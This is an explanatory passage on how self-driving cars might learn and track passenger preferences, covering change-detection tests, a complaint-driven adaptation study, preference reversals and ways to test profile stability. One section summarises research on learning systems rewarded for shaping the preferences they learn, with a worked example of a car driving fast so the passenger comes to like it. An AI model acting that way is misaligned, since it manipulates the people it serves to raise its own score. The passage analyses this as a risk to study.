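Requiring two objections out of three prevents most mistakes, including many caused by accidental inputs, and still catches most real changes. But the calculation assumes that the objections are independent, and objections made on three rainy mornings in a row are not, because they share the same weather. The car should therefore wait for objections in different conditions before it changes its plan for all conditions.

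Separate profiles for different contexts solve that problem but divide up the data. If a driver has rated 40 trips, the noise in the average rating is 0.16 times that of a single rating. Splitting those trips by rain, lateness and whether a child is aboard creates eight profiles with an average of five trips each, and the noise in a five-trip average is 0.45 times that of a single rating. Estimating one baseline and an adjustment for each condition, such as 3 km/h slower in rain, takes less data. The adjustments can start at zero and grow only as evidence accumulates. This works less well if the conditions interact, for instance if being late matters to the driver only when no child is aboard.

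To detect sudden changes, engineers can use the cumulative sum test from industrial quality control. After each trip, the system calculates how far the rating fell below the predicted rating, measured in standard deviations of the noise. It subtracts 0.5 from that figure and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. When the total passes 4, the system flags a change.

A single rating three standard deviations too low adds only 2.5 to the total, and later ordinary trips tend to bring it back down. If ratings stay two standard deviations too low, the total typically rises by 1.5 per trip and passes the alarm threshold of 4 on the third. With bell-shaped noise, a false alarm occurs about once in 340 trips. After an alarm, the car could give its old estimate a weight of only 50% for a few trips and then return to 90%. The test doesn't show why the ratings fell, so engineers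 should also check whether a software update has introduced a fault.

A profile can also store how uncertain it is. The weight given to the latest rating is then:

weight = U / (U + N)

U is the variance of the estimate and N is the variance of a single rating. For a regular passenger with U = 0.1 and N = 1, a new rating gets a weight of 9%. If the passenger returns after three months, the system could raise U to 0.5 because their preferences may have changed, and the next rating would get a weight of 33%. The estimate stays the same until new evidence arrives.

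To confirm a large update, the car can ask the driver a question such as "Slower here just for today, or from now on?" The answer distinguishes a passing circumstance from a lasting preference more quickly than observing many trips would.

### Changing priorities after complaints

In *User-Driven Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a system that revises its estimate of a passenger's priorities whenever the passenger complains. They call it human-on-the-loop because the system decides by itself and the person responds only when dissatisfied. Twenty people recruited on a university campus watched videos of a simulated self-driving car on three maps, each with four possible routes. The system scored every route for efficiency, aesthetic appeal and road condition, and recommended the one with the highest weighted sum. Every participant started with the three scores weighted equally,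 at about 0.33 each.

The system works like this:

1. The participant watches the recommended route and can complain that they dislike the road or that it is too noisy, too bumpy or too long.
2. A genetic algorithm creates many possible sets of weights and scores each one. It is meant to favour sets that stay close to the old weights, avoid the places that prompted complaints, and give more weight to whatever the participant complained about.
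3. Sets with higher scores are more likely to survive. The algorithm mixes them, makes small random changes and scores them again.
4. The best set chooses the route on the next map.

Noise counts towards aesthetic appeal. After the feedback "too noisy", under one of the researchers' suggested settings, new weights are penalized unless the weight on appeal rises from 0.33 to at least 0.43. Avoiding the place itself takes priority over this change. The formula for keeping the new weights close to the old ones has the wrong sign, presumably a misprint, and would reward large changes.

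| Result | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the recommended route | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Participants who ranked it first of the four | 4 | 12 | 19 |
| Median satisfaction, 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

All 20 participants agreed or strongly agreed that the recommendations increasingly satisfied them. The learned weights also came closer to the priorities that participants reported at the end, with the median similarity rising from 0.926 to 0.990, where 1 means identical proportions. But quite different priorities can still score high on this measure. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would score 0.94 against equal weights.

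The fall in complaints is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group whose weights stayed equal. The third map may have had a better route for most people, or participants may have become less critical. Participants also felt no bumps, and the routes took only 40 to 80 seconds, so a longer route barely inconvenienced them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have distorted how much participants cared about efficiency.

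The study also didn't test whether the system could follow preference drift. The study used equal weights in place of an outdated profile, but these were a default that participants had never chosen. The results suggest that complaints can quickly correct a poor starting profile. They don't show how the system would respond if a passenger with a settled profile were in a bad mood. The system might overreact, since a single complaint can change the weights.

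Participants' stated priorities changed during the session. Only seven of the 20 reported the same priorities before and after, and for five the similarity between the two reports was below 0.9. The person who changed most disliked long routes at first, but cared more about noise and bumps after watching videos of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't rely only on what people say their priorities are.

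### Preferences formed by the question

Alternatively, some participants may have had no settled priorities until the experiment made them think about noise and bumps. The list of possible complaints may have suggested what to notice.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a similar problem with bets in 1971. Many people preferred a good chance of a small prize to a small chance of a large one. But when asked how much each bet was worth to them, they put a higher price on the long shot. One explanation is that people construct their answer when asked, and a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize. In the same way, a passenger might choose a smooth 17-minute route over a rough 14-minute one, yet offer to pay more for the faster route because the question about money made them think about time.

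The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or confusion had caused the reversals. In 1979 they reported experiments designed to rule out these explanations, but the reversals persisted. Plott later argued that people can discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. Regular drivers get plenty of both, and the Porsche drivers' consistent habits at particular places fit his view. A new passenger comparing two animated rides has had much less practice.

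Engineers can check whether a preference depends on the question by asking about the same rides in different ways. If a passenger chooses the gentle ride, rates it higher and doesn't correct it on the road, the preference probably doesn't. If the answers conflict, the car should give more weight to what happens during real trips and make only small changes.

### Preferences shaped by the car

A learning system can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that a system trained as if preferences were fixed can be rewarded for influencing people in ways they may not want. One of its small invented examples is a recommendation system that turns someone into a conspiracy theorist because he will then enjoy its recommendations more.

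Something similar could happen in a car. Suppose a company scores each trip on the passenger's satisfaction and the time saved. A gentle trip always scores 2. The first three fast trips score −1 each, because the passenger dislikes fast driving. Later fast trips score 3, because the passenger has got used to it.

| Number of trips | Total score with gentle driving | Total score with fast driving |
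|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 40 | 48 |

A system that maximised the total score over 20 trips would drive fast from the start. The passenger's later ratings would seem to justify this, although by their original taste they would have scored all 20 trips −1.

Planning over only five trips would remove the incentive in this example, but planning less far ahead doesn't always help. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses trust later, so a recommendation system that plans only one step ahead has a stronger incentive to use it.

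If the car always follows the passenger's original preferences, it creates a different problem, called lock-in. A nervous passenger who first asks the car to take bends very slowly would never find out whether going faster is comfortable. Asking again may not help, because the passenger has still only experienced the slow ride.

They compare eight possible goals for such a system and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. One cautious goal allows a behavior only if the person would judge it at least as good as the system doing nothing by every one of their possible preferences. Fast driving would fail this test because the passenger would judge it worse than the system doing nothing by their original taste.

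This argument applies less to systems that don't plan across trips. Porsche's adaptive function copies a driver's corrections without predicting how the driver will change, so it doesn't choose actions for their effect on the driver's preferences. Drivers may still get used to whatever it does. The risk would be greater if a company trained its cars to maximise ratings or repeat bookings over several months.

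A system's influence on people isn't always harmful. Carroll and colleagues cite educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which people use partly because they want to change. A nervous passenger might likewise be glad if smooth rides made them less afraid.

Influence on preferences is difficult to define. Carroll and colleagues measure it against how preferences would have developed if the system had taken no action. But a car always drives in some style, and passengers can get used to the manufacturer's default too. A company can compare the effects of two driving styles, but it can't observe a passenger whom no style has influenced. The company can at least occasionally offer a different style within the passenger's comfort limits, tell them about it, and let them refuse.

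### Testing whether a profile is stable

To find out whether a profile describes a lasting preference, engineers can stop updating it and see how well it predicts the passenger's later choices. They should use new roads and include pairs of rides for which the learned profile and the default predict different choices. If the profile gets at least 15 of 20 such choices right, luck is an unlikely explanation, since guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. Engineers should also test the average passenger's profile and one learned from someone else on the same choices. If these predict the choices equally well, the learned profile contains little that is specific to this passenger.

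Even a perfect profile can't predict every choice, because people are inconsistent. Suppose a passenger picks the ride they really prefer 90% of the time. If they choose from the same pair twice, they will give the same answer 82% of the time:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If passengers repeat 82% of their choices on the same day, a profile that predicts 88% of choices is close to the limit of 90%.

Engineers then need to repeat the same comparisons after several weeks, with the weather, time pressure and passengers as similar as possible. If agreement with the original answers is still about 82%, there is little sign of drift. If it falls to 65%, momentary noise can't explain the whole drop. Randomly assigning some passengers to the default car in the meantime would help show whether the adaptive car caused the change.

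The last test compares the adapted car with the default one, because predicting choices well doesn't guarantee that people enjoy the rides more. The researchers first collect enough feedback from each passenger to create a profile. Half the passengers then try the adapted car first, and the other half start with the default. Neither group knows which car is which. This avoids the fixed order used in Porsche's simulator study.

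Suppose adaptation really raises satisfaction by 0.3 points, and passengers give the car they try later an extra 0.4 points because they have become more comfortable:

| Order | Adapted car's apparent advantage |
|---|---|
| Default car first | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| Adapted car first | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
| Average of both groups | 0.3 |

If researchers used only the first order, they would report more than twice the real benefit. Balancing the order removes this error if going second has the same effect in both groups. The effect could differ, because the default car might seem worse to someone who has just left a car tuned to their taste. A break between the two periods would reduce this contrast.

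The test would also need more people than most of these studies had. If the difference between a passenger's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point, researchers need almost 90 passengers for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. They should recruit more, because some passengers will drop out before the retest several weeks later.
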